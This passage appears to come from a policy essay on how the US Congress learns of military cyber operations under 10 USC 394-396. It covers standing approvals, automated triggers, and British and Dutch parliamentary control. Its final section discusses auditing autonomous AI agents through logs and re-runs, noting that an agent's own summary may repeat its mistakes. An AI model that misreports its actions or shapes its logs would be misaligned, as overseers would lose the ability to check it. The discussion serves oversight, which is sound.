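Section 394 of the U.S. Code confirms that the defence secretary may conduct cyber operations when properly authorised. It also requires the secretary to brief the four committees each quarter, as part of the briefing under section 484, on "any military activities or operations in cyberspace" from the previous quarter, including clandestine ones. It does not specify how much detail the secretary must give about each operation. Congress created the quarterly briefing in the defence act for fiscal 2013, originally to cover all offensive and significant defensive operations,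 and later expanded it.

Section 395 requires written notice of a "sensitive military cyber operation" within 48 hours after it. An operation, whether offensive or defensive, counts as sensitive if it meets three conditions:

- The US armed forces carry it out.
- They intend a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not in hostilities, or is in hostilities that it has not publicly acknowledged.
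- Officials rate at least one of several risks as medium or high, or the secretary decides that the operation should count anyway. The risks are collateral effects, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation and unintended detection.

Section 396, the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for cyber weapons*, requires the secretary to notify the committees within 48 hours after the armed forces use a cyber capability as a weapon, if a military department has approved it for that use under international law. The secretary must also send them the combined results of legal reviews each quarter. Unlike section 395, section 396 has no exception for acknowledged hostilities, so it should also apply in a declared war. But whether it covers a capability depends on what the Pentagon calls a weapon, which is as uncertain here as in legal reviews.

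Neither 48-hour duty applies to covert action, which a separate law governs, or to training exercises held with the consent of every country where the effects will occur. Section 395 also does not cover operations by private companies acting on their own under the White House's August 2026 memo, because the armed forces would not be carrying them out.

Preparatory operations are harder to classify. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change oversight of cyber operations that prepare for a later physical attack. Congress has since rewritten the definition, but it still requires an intended cyber effect, so mapping a network would probably not count.

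An automated trigger makes it unclear when the 48-hour limit starts. Suppose operators plant a tool in March and it disables a radar in August. The committees would hear about the operation five months before the effect if it counts as taking place in March, but only after the effect if it counts as taking place in August. Even then they might not hear, because a tool in a closed network may be unable to report that it has acted.

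The deadline is also long compared with how fast software can act. The automatic counterattack in the earlier example would strike about 220 times before notice of the first strike was due.

### One large operation and two hundred small ones

Suppose the defence secretary approves an operation to shut down the air-defence network of a country the United States is not fighting, and staff rate the risk of retaliation as high. Section 395 requires the secretary to notify the four committees within 48 hours. If the tool is an approved weapon, section 396 requires notice too, and the operation also belongs in the next quarterly briefing.

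Now suppose a senior commander signs one standing approval for brief interruptions of the same country's military data links. Over three months, field teams start 120 interruptions and software triggers another 80. For each interruption, staff rate every risk as low.

| Duty | One large operation | Two hundred small effects |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a sensitive operation (section 395) | Singly, within 48 hours | Not at all, unless the secretary chooses to report them |
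| Notice of a weapon's use (section 396) | Singly, if the Pentagon treats the tool as a weapon | Up to 200 notices if it treats the tool as a weapon, otherwise none |
| Results of legal reviews (section 396) | In aggregate, each quarter | In aggregate, and one review may cover all 200 |
| Briefing on operations (sections 394 and 484) | Each quarter, probably singly | Each quarter, probably in aggregate |

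How the committees learn of the small effects depends heavily on definitions. American lawyers generally do not regard a temporary interruption as an attack, so the Pentagon could conclude that nobody had used the tool as a weapon. The committees might then learn about all 200 from one line in a quarterly briefing, perhaps three months or more after the first.

Rating each effect separately can also hide a high total risk, even if each rating is honest. Suppose that each of the 200 interruptions has a 2 per cent chance of seriously harming a bystander, which staff rate as low. On average, the series would cause serious harm four times. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such case is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent.

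The Pentagon could avoid this by treating the standing approval as one operation and rating all 200 effects together. Section 395 does not clearly require or forbid that. But the secretary must give the committees the procedures for complying with the section and tell them about changes at least 14 days in advance, so they can find out how the Pentagon counts operations. A simple amendment would help more, for example by requiring notice of any standing approval when a commander signs it, and again whenever the number of effects or the estimated total harm passes a set level.

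In an acknowledged war, section 395 would apply to neither case. *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (The Defense Post, 2026) reports that Congress's compromise defence bill sets no limits on the war with Iran. Congress would therefore learn of cyber effects in that war mainly through the notices about weapons and the quarterly briefings. The wartime exception has some logic, because a cyber effect is less likely to start a war when one is already under way. But a cyber effect can still harm civilians or expose an intelligence source, and the exception applies even to operations that carry those risks.

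### What Congress has changed

The defence act for fiscal 2026 bans spending money to change the authorities of Cyber Command's head, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The ban could help Congress by keeping responsibility with an officer it can easily identify and question, though it might not stop that officer from signing a broad standing approval. The act also requires tabletop exercises that compare ways of commanding cyber operations, which could give lawmakers evidence about delegation before they have to decide on it. The service's selected list of provisions includes no change to the four reporting sections.

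The act for fiscal 2027 was nearly complete when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December 2026. The committee's June draft shows what it wanted, although negotiators often change or drop provisions in such drafts.

In that draft, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would also be the Pentagon's chief information officer and principal cyber adviser. A more senior civilian could challenge the generals more easily, but would also have to keep the Pentagon's own networks running, which could leave less time to oversee offensive operations. The committee also wanted an independent review of whether Cyber Command could handle its growing authorities.

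Another provision would let Cyber Command pay companies to gain and maintain access to foreign networks with their own equipment and staff, under the direct supervision of cleared officials. This might ease the shortage of operators, but the work would probably fall outside section 395, because gaining access is not yet an effect and it is debatable whether the armed forces would be "carrying out" the operation. The committees might hear about it only in a quarterly briefing. In a separate intelligence bill, the U.S. Congress considered limiting intelligence agencies' support for offensive cyber operations by non-government organisations.

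The Senate committee called for a department-wide system to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed", along with security standards for them and a central record of incidents. The House Armed Services Committee had its own plan for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident record could reveal a pattern that section 395 misses, because a hundred minor failures by the same agent would appear in one place. The record would help legislators only if they could search it, or at least see regular totals.

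More reporting would not necessarily improve the relationship between Congress and the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between them. Committees that distrust the department's ratings need a way to check them, which more briefings would not provide.

### Britain and the Netherlands

British governments can deploy forces without a vote in Parliament. In 2011 the government accepted that the House of Commons should normally have a chance to debate a deployment first, and in 2013 members voted down military action in Syria. But in 2018 the government joined air strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites without consulting Parliament. Deeks concludes that the custom covers only planned offensive deployments of forces, which would exclude most highly autonomous cyber operations.

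The Dutch parliament has more formal power. Deeks lists the Netherlands among the countries that, at least on paper, require parliamentary approval before sending troops abroad, and Dutch legislators can also approve a mission's mandate, operating guidelines and duration. But an operator in The Hague can disable a foreign server without any troops being sent abroad, so parliament might have no vote on it.

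Spreading cyber capabilities to field units could strengthen parliamentary control in countries where parliament oversees troop deployments, such as the Netherlands. If a Dutch team took an antenna abroad to get within range of a closed network, that would be a troop deployment, and members of parliament could ask what effects its mandate allowed. They would have less opportunity to ask if the soldiers had already left software in the network and gone home.

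Small parliaments may also lack the staff to use the powers they have. Deeks cites Hungary's defence committee, which had a budget of €4,000 in 2004. She suggests that allies share their experience of regulating these tools, and perhaps details of the tools themselves.

### Could software be easier to review than people?

In later work, Deeks treats secrecy and AI as two parts of the same oversight problem. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews her book on how to hold the executive accountable when agencies use AI mostly in classified settings. Secrecy hides what an agency does, and even the agency may not know why an AI system reached its result. In her Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that overseers who already have trouble detecting unlawful acts will also have to work out whether using a particular AI tool is lawful.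 She offers no single solution.

Software can record every command it gives, whereas an officer may forget, misremember or lie about a decision. Deeks suggested in 2020 that transparent algorithms might be easier to audit afterwards than human decision-makers. Anthropic, for example, searched about 481 million transcripts for unauthorised intrusions, and no inspector could interview enough officers to search human decisions on that scale. Reviewers can also run the same software again with one fact changed, such as a clearer sign that the target is a hospital, and see whether it still attacks.

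This argument is persuasive for the 200 small effects. A reviewer could sort them by target, find the ones that came closest to the limits and examine those in detail. Doing this with 200 short reports from tired field teams would be much harder.

The reviewers would need far more access than a quarterly briefing provides, including the original logs, because a summary written by the agent may repeat its mistakes. To check whether each action was within its limits, they would also need the standing approval, the list of forbidden systems and the intelligence that analysts had at the time. To re-run the software, they would need the exact version used that day and its test results. The unit that used the tool should not be able to edit the logs or choose which ones to hand over.

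Few legislators could do this work themselves. Deeks proposes funding more technical staff, training them in machine learning and letting them watch military tests. She also proposes an independent commission of experts with security clearances, which would report to the legislature and publish unclassified versions of its reports. Her models are Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the American Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Such bodies can be fragile. In January 2025 President Trump removed the American board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

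Even a perfect log records only what the software could observe. It may show that an agent disabled a router at 14:05, but not that a clinic behind the router lost its patient records. Someone has to receive the clinic's complaint, match it to an operation that may still be secret, and find out what happened to the patients.

The Pentagon had staff for this kind of work in a civilian-protection programme that it started in 2022 and removed in 2026. The programme grew out of criticism of air strikes, so how well it would have handled cyber effects is uncertain. Its removal did not change the law of war, and commanders can still order an investigation. But reporters and satellite images can reveal a bombed clinic without the military's help, whereas staff at a clinic whose computers fail may blame a faulty update and never complain. Without staff assigned to look for such cases, the committees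 could receive complete logs of all 200 effects and still not know whether anyone had been hurt.
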